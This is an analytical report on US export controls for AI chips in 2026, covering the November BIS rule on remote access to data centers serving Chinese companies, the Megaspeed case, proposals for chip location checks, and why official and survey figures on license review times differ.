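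The war with Iran is the larger threat to the later phases. Iranian strikes hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a target. By September, according to Reuters' sources, the UAE was drawing up plans to replace the single campus with smaller, protected sites around the country, some of them underground (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Reuters could not establish whether the UAE had approved the new plan or how it would affect cost and timing.

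Protecting a site with walls and blast-resistant panels adds about 5% to 7% to its cost, according to a security firm quoted in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues. Just Security tested a harsher case, with a six-month construction delay, 10% higher costs for everything except the computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the investment. Under those assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

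The war drew senior US officials away from chip exports from late February, according to Bloomberg's account of licensing delays at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). But it later helped the UAE. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's support for the US campaign as a reason for its better status.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), a tracking page based partly on satellite images, projects that the site will reach 1 gigawatt in early 2028. At its full 5 gigawatts, the campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Winston Ma, a New York University professor and AI investor, told Bloomberg that the Gulf's largest projects could end up with "empty servers" without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies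 and clear US rules.

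## Licenses for overseas data centers, remote access and diversion

American cloud companies are due to use most of the chips going to the UAE. In Southeast Asia, other operators bought Nvidia's chips to serve Chinese customers, who could legally rent computing power on chips they could not buy. On November 19, 2026, BIS began requiring a license for chips used in the largest of these services, wherever the data center is. The same rule also required a license for most shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

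### How Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy

Export controls cover goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands. A developer in Hangzhou who trains a model on a server in Malaysia sends data and instructions over a network and gets results back, but the chips stay in Malaysia. BIS had long treated this as a service outside its rules. It took a similar view of software, as Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A foreigner could run a program on an American server without this counting as an export, as long as they could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

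Under the parent test, a Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba needed a license to receive a single advanced chip, but it could rent thousands from an unrelated Malaysian company without one. When BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, it required buyers in China to screen remote users (Federal Register, 2026), but an operator in Malaysia with more powerful Blackwell chips had no comparable duty.

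Chinese companies used the remote-access gap early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* notes that iFlytek, a Chinese speech recognition company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

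Congress considered closing the gap by law. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025, and the House passed it on January 12, 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that the Senate version has sponsors from both parties. The bill had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November.

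### The new end-use control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted without waiting for that law because it already had authority over the chips themselves. An exporter now needs a license if it has "knowledge" that advanced AI chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Group D:5 includes China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, but Chinese companies are the main target. BIS says that it will review these applications case by case, and that it wants to make it harder for such companies to train advanced models.

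BIS's regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. A chip seller therefore can't protect itself by not asking who will rent the servers. BIS expects exporters, data centers and foreign foundries to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them indirectly, such as a parent company in Shenzhen that owns a tenant registered in Singapore.

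**Later changes of use.** A data center may start serving Chinese companies long after its chips arrive. BIS's regulations count a change in how an item is used within a foreign country as an in-country transfer, even though nothing crosses a border. The operator, or whoever else makes the change, then needs a license. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale.

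The control also covers chips inside foreign-made servers. Under BIS's usual *de minimis* rules, a foreign product can be exempt from US controls if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Companies cannot use this exemption here if they know of a use that requires a license.

No license is needed for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS considers these less dangerous than training advanced models. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, gives the shopping company Sea Limited and TikTok's local operations as examples of businesses that could benefit. However, the same chips can also train language models. An operator relying on the exemption would need a way to know what its tenant was running, but many cloud companies avoid monitoring this for privacy reasons.

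The rule covers only exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, which leaves a large gap. A company that buys chips in the United States for an American data center does none of these, so it apparently needs no license to rent the chips to a Chinese developer. The Remote Access Security Act could cover such rentals. The Institute for Security and Technology describes computing power hosted in the United States as one of the bill's targets.

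### How many chips cross the threshold

The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 H200s are enough to exceed the limit of 12,000,000. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach it.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit | Eight-chip servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 28 |

At the reported price of $27,000 each, 758 H200s would cost about $20.5 million. The limit is even smaller in terms of power, since 223 chips of the B300's generation would use about 650 kilowatts at Just Security's estimate of 2.9 kilowatts per chip. That is 0.3% of the power of the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. A single Chinese tenant could push any data center built to train large models over the limit.

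The limit applies to the computing power that Chinese companies can use, regardless of the site's size. Suppose a German company has 4,000 H200s in Frankfurt and rents 500 of them to a Chinese AI developer. Those 500 chips have a combined TPP of 7,916,000, so no license is necessary. The developer then asks for another 300 at the company's site in Warsaw.

Whether the German company needs a license depends on how its Frankfurt and Warsaw sites work together. BIS combines the TPP of "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the two sites are linked, the developer's 800 chips have a TPP of 12,665,600, and the company needs a license before it provides the extra service. If the sites are separate, each is below the limit. If the developer uses 100 of the 800 chips only to recommend products to shoppers, and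 BIS leaves those out, the total falls to 11,082,400 and the company doesn't need a license.

It is less clear how to count several Chinese tenants at one site. BIS's explanation refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to services for "companies". Two unrelated tenants with 400 H200s each would exceed the limit only if BIS counted them together, so a cautious operator would add them up. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the counting method to be key subjects of public comment, and advises operators to consider separating the servers that Chinese companies use from the rest.

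The limit also applies only to computing speed, not to how long a customer may rent. At 16-bit precision, 12,000,000 TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. A tenant just below the limit that used 40% of this peak rate for a year would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, close to the 10^25 threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The rule would therefore slow the training of a large model on rented chips more than prevent it. It also appears not to limit the total computing power that one Chinese company may rent from unconnected data centers.

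### Services that were already running

Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, 2026 (until February 17, 2027) to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions". The rest of the rule applied immediately. Several early news reports misread the 90-day period. Garekar describes it as a delay before the rule takes effect, and Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as time for companies with pending chip sales.

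Operators must have the license by February 17, not just a pending application. BIS's ordinary procedure can take 90 days, so only an operator that filed on the day the rule took effect could count on an answer in time, and only if nothing paused the review. If the review took 62 days, the average BIS reports for 2025, an operator would have to file by December 17. BIS has not explained what happens to a service whose application is still pending at the deadline.

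The penalty for missing the deadline is also vague. BIS cannot easily seize a server in Johor, but it can deny the operator the next generation of chips. That threat is serious for a company still expanding, but much weaker for one that has all the chips it needs.

Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies remotely. Many operators of those projects presumably relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions. If BIS now believes that some of the projects were unlawful, an operator may hesitate to describe its existing service in a license application.

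### Shipments to the five Asian and Latin American countries

The license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil depends on the destination and is separate from the control on data centers serving Chinese companies. It has no 12,000,000 TPP threshold, so even a single server with advanced chips can need a license. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

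The exemption for companies with a US parent depends on reports from the exporter. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the reports are due monthly. The Bureau of Industry and Security has published filing instructions, which it warns may change. The exemption covers only the destination requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a license if it will provide Chinese companies with more than the permitted amount of computing power.

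| Buyer and site | Computing power for Chinese companies | License for destination? | License for end use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company, Johor | None | No, if the exporter reports | No |
| American company, Johor | Above the limit | No, if the exporter reports | Yes |
| Malaysian company, Johor | None | Yes | No |
| Malaysian company, Johor | Above the limit | Yes | Yes |
| German company, Frankfurt | Below the limit | No | No |
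| German company, Frankfurt | Above the limit | No | Yes |

The third row covers buyers with no Chinese business. A Malaysian bank that wants its own AI servers must now wait for BIS approval, though it could immediately rent similar chips from a nearby American cloud company. Garekar calls this a "two-tier operating environment". It gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google an advantage over local competitors that depends little on how carefully each company screens its customers.

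The rule gives certain shipments already on their way a conditional 30-day grace period, which ends on December 19, 2026. Servers that were still in the seller's warehouse apparently do not qualify, even if the buyer had paid for them. The seller has to apply for a license, and the buyer's building may be empty while it waits.

BIS also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Their countries could face import restrictions, further license requirements and a less favorable status under US export controls, and BIS could place individual foreign companies on the Entity List. These threats give the five governments a reason to investigate data centers in their countries, including those that have broken no local law.

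### How governments and industry responded

Singapore's digital and trade ministries responded within hours. In a joint statement quoted by Garekar, they said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and asking the US government about its scope. They were also exploring how to secure "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. The ministries said Singapore did not condone companies using their association with the country to evade other countries' export controls. They did not publicly oppose the rule or promise to enforce it.

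"Trusted access" suggests something like the exemption for American companies or the list of approved recipients that BIS created for the UAE. Singapore has a reasonable case for similar treatment, since its police had already run checks with US agents. Garekar writes that the rule could end Southeast Asia's data center boom and complicate US technology diplomacy there. That seems too strong for now, because American companies can keep building and other buyers can still get licenses. The outcome will depend largely on how long those licenses take.

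Industry lawyers have focused on compliance. Morrison Foerster says the industry generally expected some of the changes, but that the unexpected ones will have major implications for a broad set of businesses. Operators may need to trace who owns their customers, review multiyear capacity contracts, and decide whether to keep Chinese tenants. BIS issued the rule without seeking comments first, but it will accept them until January 19, 2027, and could still change the text.

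### The Megaspeed case

The best-known example behind the rule is Megaspeed International, a data center company based in Singapore. It uses chips housed in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, to provide computing power to Chinese companies. According to Garekar, Megaspeed and similar companies have bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion.

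US officials are concerned that the company rented computing power to Chinese customers, which Garekar says was legal until the US government acted in November. They are also concerned that it sent some of its chips to China, which would have been a violation. Press accounts often conflate the two, but proof that the company rented computing power to Chinese customers would not be evidence that it sent chips to China.

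Investigators have confirmed only part of the story. The US Commerce and Justice Departments set out their version in a joint statement on November 16, reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press article:

- Commerce opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024.
- In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company.
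- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang.
- The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The departments promised to pursue Megaspeed for "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Its wider investigation includes Super Micro, an American server maker and Nvidia partner. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests, particularly on Super Micro.

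US officials also suspect that Alice Huang is a Chinese spy, which Jensen Huang disputes. He briefly resigned from Nvidia after the disclosure of a relationship with her. Neither the relationship nor the suspicion shows where Megaspeed's chips went.

At a Senate hearing on December 3, Jensen Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Lawmakers indicated their own investigation would continue. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed somewhat supports its defense, but it came only after Commerce had asked for records. By then, Megaspeed had probably received most of the chips in dispute.

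### What is known about smuggling

Huang also told the Senate that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reports in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In May 2025, he had said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. The change matters because Nvidia knows more than anyone else outside government about who buys its products.

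Sellers on China's unofficial market were already offering Blackwell servers, which BIS does not allow into the country. Some offers may have been fraudulent, but the servers had a known market price, which suggests that at least some chips were arriving.

Smuggling usually starts with a lawful sale. A distributor or data center buys the servers in a country where it is allowed to have them, and a company in the supply chain later lies about where they are going or who will use them. Nvidia may have no contact with that company. The number of chips smuggled this way is very uncertain, because successful smugglers leave no record and customs officers seize an unknown share.

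The five-country requirement should help somewhat, because BIS can now examine a buyer in Malaysia before the servers leave the factory. Its value depends on whether reviewers can tell a real data center from a front. The risk ratings in the applications for China were all "low," which is not encouraging. Inspections after delivery would be a better test, but BIS would need enough officers to count servers in five more countries.

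### Whether Commerce acted too slowly

Exporters complain that BIS takes too long to approve sales, but in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments. He suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood "both sides of it".

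Commerce's timeline is only a partial answer to Bessent's complaint. It shows that the department was investigating by 2024 and inspected Megaspeed in 2025, so it did not ignore the company. But the complaint was about restrictions, and about 17 months passed between Nvidia's "no sell" decision and the November rule. Nvidia's list bound only Nvidia, so server makers and distributors could have continued to sell to Megaspeed unless they had made similar decisions. Late in October 2026, Megaspeed was still building a large data center in Kota Tinggi, Malaysia.

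The authorship of the rule supports Bessent's complaint. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The White House probably would not have gone around the responsible office if it had been satisfied with that office's progress. BIS may also have wanted readers to know that it did not write the rule.

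Similarly, BIS added no organizations to the Entity List in the months after October 2025, when Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce. The administration probably did not want to endanger the truce, which fits Trump's account of Lutnick's motives. A shortage of good cases could also explain the pause, but that is less likely because BIS had been adding Chinese companies regularly before then.

Listing a company suspected of diversion is one of the quickest ways to stop its purchases, and BIS can do it without writing a new rule for a whole region. BIS has instead relied on a broad rule that has delayed thousands of potential buyers in five countries, most of whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

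### Proposals to check where chips are

The Chip Security Act would let the government find out where an exported chip is after the sale. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025. In that version, the Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to require that controlled AI chips have a way to verify their location before they are exported. Licensed exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorized place or that someone had tampered with it. Senators were still pursuing chip-tracking legislation in mid-November 2026, according to ABC News, so tracking was not yet required by law.

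One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it responds to a message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 1,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Guangzhou, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, a round trip of at least 26 milliseconds.

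The method gives a maximum distance rather than an address. A fast answer proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may mean only that the network is busy or the server is offline for repairs. BIS would need to decide how many missed or slow answers justify an inspection. The chip must also authenticate itself so that another device cannot answer in its place.

Nvidia has objected to mandatory controls built into its hardware. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hidden means of access or shutdown would create weaknesses that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. This is a good argument against a remote off switch but a weaker one against a location check, which can run as visible software and need not give anyone control of the chip. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software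 that could show which country its chips were in.

The commercial objection to location tracking is harder to answer. China's internet regulator cited tracking proposals when it summoned Nvidia over the H20, and other foreign buyers may also dislike a chip that reports its position to an American company or government. Some will switch if they have a good alternative. Fewer would switch from the most advanced chips, for which Nvidia's customers have fewer alternatives.

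In the Megaspeed case, location checks could have shown whether servers bought for Malaysia had gone to China, but they would not have detected customers in China using servers that stayed in Malaysia. BIS would still have to rely on data centers to identify their tenants.

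## How long reviews take, and why the figures disagree

Since November 2026, most companies in Malaysia or Brazil that want their own AI servers have had to wait for BIS to approve the sale. BIS says its reviews take 62 days on average, but most of the technology exporters in one survey reported averages above 180 days. Both figures can be accurate because they are based on different goods and different ways of handling unfinished reviews.

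### The official averages

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 37 days to process an application in fiscal 2022 (*FY 2022 Annual Report*) and 38 days in fiscal 2023 (*Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*). The averages for 2024 and 2025 are much higher, according to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*.

| Period | Applications processed | Average days |
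|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | 40,765 | 37 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 |
| Calendar 2024 | Not given | 60 |
| Calendar 2025 | About 30,500 | 62 |

In her July 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Elizabeth Warren compares 2025 with 2023 and calls the increase in review times "stark". BIS compares 2025 with 2024 and finds almost no change. Of the 24-day increase since 2023, 22 days came before the Trump administration took office. BIS has not explained the jump in 2024, and Warren asks for that year's annual report, which the law requires.

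The official figures also give a rough estimate of how many applications are in process at once. If BIS decides about as many applications as it receives, that number equals the daily intake multiplied by the average wait. In fiscal 2023, 104 applications a day with an average wait of 38 days gave about 3,950 in process. In 2025, 84 a day with an average wait of 62 days gave about 5,200. By this estimate, the number in process grew by nearly a third while BIS processed about 20% fewer applications.

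BIS would have had thousands of applications in process even in a good year, so the common complaint that thousands were in limbo, which Marine Link attributed to Reuters' sources in August 2025, is less striking. A US official's remark in the same report that the backlog was the longest in more than three decades is more serious.

### What exporters report

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a US trade group, collected review times from members including Intel and AMD. Their license applications for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to the Bloomberg report reprinted by TTNews. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that chips need a license for those countries only if they have a possible use in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. So although sales to allies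 should be among the easiest to approve, the 76-day average may cover only the few that raise a specific concern.

The longest times come from a survey that CSIS ran between January and March 2026. SIA and two other trade associations distributed it to their members, and 31 companies gave substantive answers. About two-thirds were in the semiconductor industry, and 94% had more than 500 employees. When CSIS asked for their average review times:

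- 56% gave a figure above 180 days
- 33% gave a figure between 300 and 390 days, and are also part of the 56%
- 22% gave a figure within the legal limit of 90 days

These percentages fit 27 answers, which would make them 15, nine and six companies. With so few answers, one or two can change the results. *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*, from the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, gives the same survey's figures as 58% above 180 days and 31% above 300, which would fit 26 answers. It also reports that 78% of respondents saw "significant increases" in review times, but in CSIS's own account, 78% reported an increase and 67% called it significant.

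CSIS also found a median review time of 210 days among 20 companies that listed China as a primary market, and 135 days among seven that did not. It did not ask companies to time their China applications separately, so the 210-day median may also reflect applications for other countries.

The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, surveyed companies in July 2026 and received 31 responses, mainly from technology, manufacturing, energy and healthcare firms. Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* reports that 66% had applications that had been pending for at least three months, and 31% had applications that had been pending for one to two years. Most (56%) said comparable licenses had taken one to three months before this administration. The figures for pending applications don't measure the average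 wait, since a company with 50 quick approvals and one application stuck since 2025 would still count among the 31%.

### Why the figures differ

Few of the applications in BIS's average involve AI chips. In fiscal 2023, nearly half were for firearms or for military items whose licensing BIS had taken over from the State Department. BIS expected its January 2026 rule on China to add only 100 applications a year. If BIS took 300 days over each of 100 chip applications and 62 days over each of the other 30,400, its average would rise only to 62.8 days. AI chip reviews could therefore become extremely slow without noticeably changing the average, which counts every application equally even though one chip application can cover hundreds of thousands of chips.

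Review times also depended on the destination, even when the system as a whole was fast. In fiscal 2022, applications for China took about 77 days on average, compared with about 40 for all applications, according to testimony by Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, reported by the South China Morning Post.

BIS counts each application once and CSIS counts each company once, so an exporter with a thousand quick licenses has no more influence on the CSIS results than one with three slow ones. Companies with bad experiences were also more likely to respond, as CSIS acknowledges, and the associations that sent out the survey have an interest in faster licensing. Still, 77% of respondents had dealt with BIS licensing for more than ten years, so they probably know how long a normal wait is.

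The official average also covers only applications that BIS has finished processing. Suppose BIS receives 100 applications, decides 90 of them in 30 days each, and still has the other 10 on hold after 300 days. The average for the decided cases is 30 days. Counting every case at its age so far gives a very different result:

(90 × 30 + 10 × 300) / 100 = 57 days

The true average will be higher still, because the last 10 companies are still waiting.

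Clearing old cases raises the average. If BIS decides those 10 cases the next year, after 400 days each, along with 90 new applications that take 30 days each, its average for that year will be 67 days, even though new applicants wait no longer than before. The average can therefore rise because BIS is working through a backlog, or stay steady while it sets cases aside.

BIS counts applications that it returns without action as processed, and these made up 13% of the total in fiscal 2023. If a seller files again after a return, one long wait can enter the statistics as two shorter ones. BIS also does not explain in its annual reports whether the average review time includes days when the 90-day clock is stopped, such as when a seller is answering questions.

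### What the delays cost exporters

In the CSIS survey, 54% of companies said they had lost business or contracts because of licensing delays, and 62% said the delays had damaged relationships with customers. Some also paid to store goods they could not ship. Of those willing to give the value of their exports awaiting review, 76% reported more than $10 million. The largest figures were $100 million, $160 million, $600 million and $6.5 billion.

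CSIS calls the last figure an extreme outlier that may cover a company's whole product line. AI chips have increased the scale of licensed trade, so $6.5 billion for one company is less implausible than it looks beside the fiscal 2023 total of $8.5 billion for all US exports under BIS licenses. The H200s that BIS had reportedly approved for China by May 2026 would cost about $15.7 billion.

In the US-China Business Council survey, 36% of respondents reported losses of at least tens of millions of dollars from delayed licenses, 73% had lost sales to Chinese competitors, and 55% to other foreign competitors. All three percentages are rounded multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that only 11 companies answered these questions. If so, four companies reported the large losses. Zheng writes that delays are costing the United States billions in exports. A single large chip or equipment maker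 could lose that much, but the survey is too small to support a national estimate.

Neither survey separates the effect of slow licensing from that of Chinese policy. Beijing has been telling companies to buy domestic chips, so some customers would have switched to Chinese suppliers even if BIS had answered in a week. Customers may also wait for a license, so a delayed export isn't necessarily lost.

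### What slowed the reviews

Around February 5, 2025, BIS stopped processing many new applications. Buchanan's *Department of Commerce Pauses Processing of All New Export License Applications* (2025), a law firm's notice, reports that licensing officers said they had instructions to "hold without action" all new applications filed after that date. SIA told its members that BIS had not imposed a formal hold, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). The difference would have mattered little to applicants, since SIA also said that the acting head of BIS, James Rockas, had asked to review licenses and that officers had put some on hold in the meantime.

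BIS resumed some processing in late February, then reimposed and lifted the pause several times. In June, BIS official Tim Mooney told a committee of industry advisers that licenses were moving, though some were taking longer. One adviser replied that they had seen no license issued since January. Katherine Moy, a trade lawyer at Microsoft, said the process had "basically ground to a halt", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025).

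The pause probably explains much of SIA's 76-day average, which covers the same months. It cannot explain the official average of 60 days for 2024, and it seems to have had little effect on the official average for 2025, which was only two days higher. The pause may have held up too few applications to raise the 2025 figure much, or many of the applications on hold may still have been pending at the end of the year and so did not count toward the average.

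BIS says the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 slowed reviews. At 62 days per review, about a sixth of a year's applications are in process at any time. If all work had stopped for 43 days, the extra wait for those applications would have added about seven days to the annual average, and applications that arrived during the shutdown would have added two or three more. In that case, the average review would have been faster in 2025 than in 2024 without the shutdown. The real effect was probably smaller, since BIS says only that reviews slowed. A 43-day shutdown cannot explain 300-day reviews, and it began after the period that SIA measured.

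Staffing was a problem before 2025. BIS's licensing unit had 217 positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024, GAO found, although the number of applications BIS processed each year rose 53% between 2013 and 2023. BIS as a whole then lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, according to federal personnel data cited by Bloomberg. By Bloomberg's own count, nearly a fifth of the licensing unit left, including the director responsible for semiconductor licensing. Several people said at least 15 licensing officers had left. In August 2025 a former official named Kirk, now a lawyer at Gibson Dunn, said cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting effort, had left licensing almost "stagnant" (Export Compliance Daily, *US Export Licensing Has Almost Become Stagnant, Former Official Says*, 2025).

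But the smaller staff explains little of the slowdown by itself. Applications reportedly fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025, so even with 19% fewer staff, there were only about 5% more applications per person. The loss of experience may have mattered more. Ten of the licensing unit's 12 most senior posts changed hands after the start of 2025, some more than once, and companies in the CSIS survey complained that BIS had too few people who understood semiconductors.

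Disagreements between departments had also been slowing chip licenses since before 2025. The Operating Committee, which handles these disputes, reviewed 446 cases in fiscal 2022 and 614 in fiscal 2023. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving 'Many' Huawei Applications, Official Says* (2024), a BIS official named Albanese acknowledged that disputes overwhelmed the committee after BIS tightened its chip controls in October 2023, but said BIS had since resolved most of the problems and expected review times to improve.

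Those disputes could have badly delayed AI chips, but they were too few to explain the jump in the overall average in 2024. The 614 cases were only 1.6% of applications in fiscal 2023. At that share, each disputed case would have had to take more than three and a half years longer to raise the average by 22 days. Even if the number of disputes had tripled, each would have had to take about 450 days longer. Something else must have slowed ordinary applications, and the public record does not show what.

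Kessler's review of individual licenses cannot explain the increase in 2024 either, because he took office in March 2025. It could explain some of the delays since then, including ones unrelated to China. Jim Anzalone, a trade consultant, told Reuters that licenses for sensors, radars and sonar were late for Latin America and other regions. But BIS doesn't publish how long applications spend at each stage, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the time is due to Kessler's office and how much to other departments.

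Policy holds on China would explain some of the longest waits, but China applications were already slower in fiscal 2022, when they took about 1.9 times the overall average. In the CSIS survey, the median for China exporters was about 1.6 times that of the other companies, although the groups are not strictly comparable. A hold aimed only at China would also not explain why companies without a major Chinese market had a median of 135 days.

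A fall in applications explains part of the fall in licenses processed, but it should have made reviews faster. The person familiar with BIS's operations cited the 15% drop in applications and the shutdown when denying that tighter control had caused a backlog. Two other people told Bloomberg that BIS processed about 25% fewer licenses in 2025. If both percentages are right, and BIS kept pace with new applications in 2024, it received about 4,000 more applications in 2025 than it processed. That would be a backlog by most definitions, though the estimate depends on anonymous sources. BIS could settle the matter by publishing how many applications are pending and how long they have been pending.

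### Proposals to speed up reviews

Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced a House bill in April 2026 that would require BIS to report much of this information to Congress. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026), BIS would report average and median processing times every quarter, broken down by country and item classification. The figures for classification 3A090, which covers AI chips, would reveal how long those reviews take.

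The bill would also require BIS to report how many applications have been pending for 90 days or more, with a summary of the reasons. That count would include cases that the official average leaves out. But BIS would not have to report how old those cases are, so an application pending for 91 days would count the same as one pending for two years. Breaking the count into a few age bands would fix this.

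The bill's deadline is less strict than its title suggests. BIS "should" decide within 90 days of submission, and must explain the delay to the applicant if it has not decided after 120 days. BIS would face no penalty for missing the target, and the applicant would not get a license as a result. The bill also calls for an audit by GAO, which could examine individual files to find out where delays occur.

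CSIS recommends more licensing officers, especially people with semiconductor expertise, but the administration has put most of its effort into enforcement. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress for money to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. He requested only 38 more positions in the licensing unit, to be filled by engineers and technical experts who would support enforcement.

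Adding investigators could leave less time for licensing. Investigators need licensing staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to determine whether a suspicious export required a license, and more investigators will probably request more of these determinations. BIS made more than 3,400 of them in fiscal 2023. Its November 2026 rule also added to its workload. BIS has no long-term workforce plan showing how many officers this work requires. The Government Accountability Office recommended that it write one, and the Commerce Department agreed.

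Delegating routine cases to career staff, another CSIS recommendation, could help sooner than hiring, because BIS wouldn't have to wait for Congress or train anyone. If senior officials are the bottleneck, new licensing officers would only send them applications faster. Repeat sales of the same item to a known buyer in an allied country seem like good cases to start with. Senior officials could check a sample of the decisions afterward to catch mistakes, and they would still review cases such as a first order from a new data center company in a country with a diversion problem.

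Better communication would let companies plan around reviews, though it would not shorten them. Only 8% of CSIS's respondents called BIS "very responsive". Several had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application, and smaller exporters may not be able to afford that. Automatic status updates would remove much of the advantage of hiring such firms. BIS is instead engaging less with industry as it concentrates on enforcement, according to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026).

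### Whether hard cases deserve long reviews

The administration defends its closer scrutiny as a break with careless licensing under Biden. A thorough review of a large chip order can involve tracing the buyer's owners, consulting intelligence agencies and inspecting a site. If BIS approves an order it should have refused, it has little chance of recovering the chips. Avoiding that mistake is worth an extra two months, particularly when the buyer has no track record.

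This is a good reason for some reviews to take longer than average, and CSIS accepts that China applications may raise more complex security questions. But it does not justify time when nobody is examining the application, such as when it is waiting for policy guidance.

Exporters add that many delays have no security benefit, because the customer can buy elsewhere. In the US-China Business Council survey, 82% said the items in their pending applications had comparable foreign alternatives. The companies judged this themselves and had a commercial reason to say yes. The argument is also weaker for the most advanced AI chips than for ordinary equipment, because those chips have few foreign substitutes.

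When BIS has already decided not to allow a type of sale, a prompt denial would serve both sides better than a long hold. The seller would learn the reasons and could appeal or offer the goods to another customer. BIS denied only 2% of applications in fiscal 2023, but an application left pending for two years stops the sale just as effectively and isn't counted as a denial.

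## When a slow license delays a data center

A review causes a deployment delay, meaning that the data center starts useful work later than it otherwise would have, only if it makes the chips arrive after everything else is ready. If the building still has no power when the chips arrive, even a very late license hasn't delayed the data center, because chips that came sooner would have sat in storage.

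### From the order to a working data center

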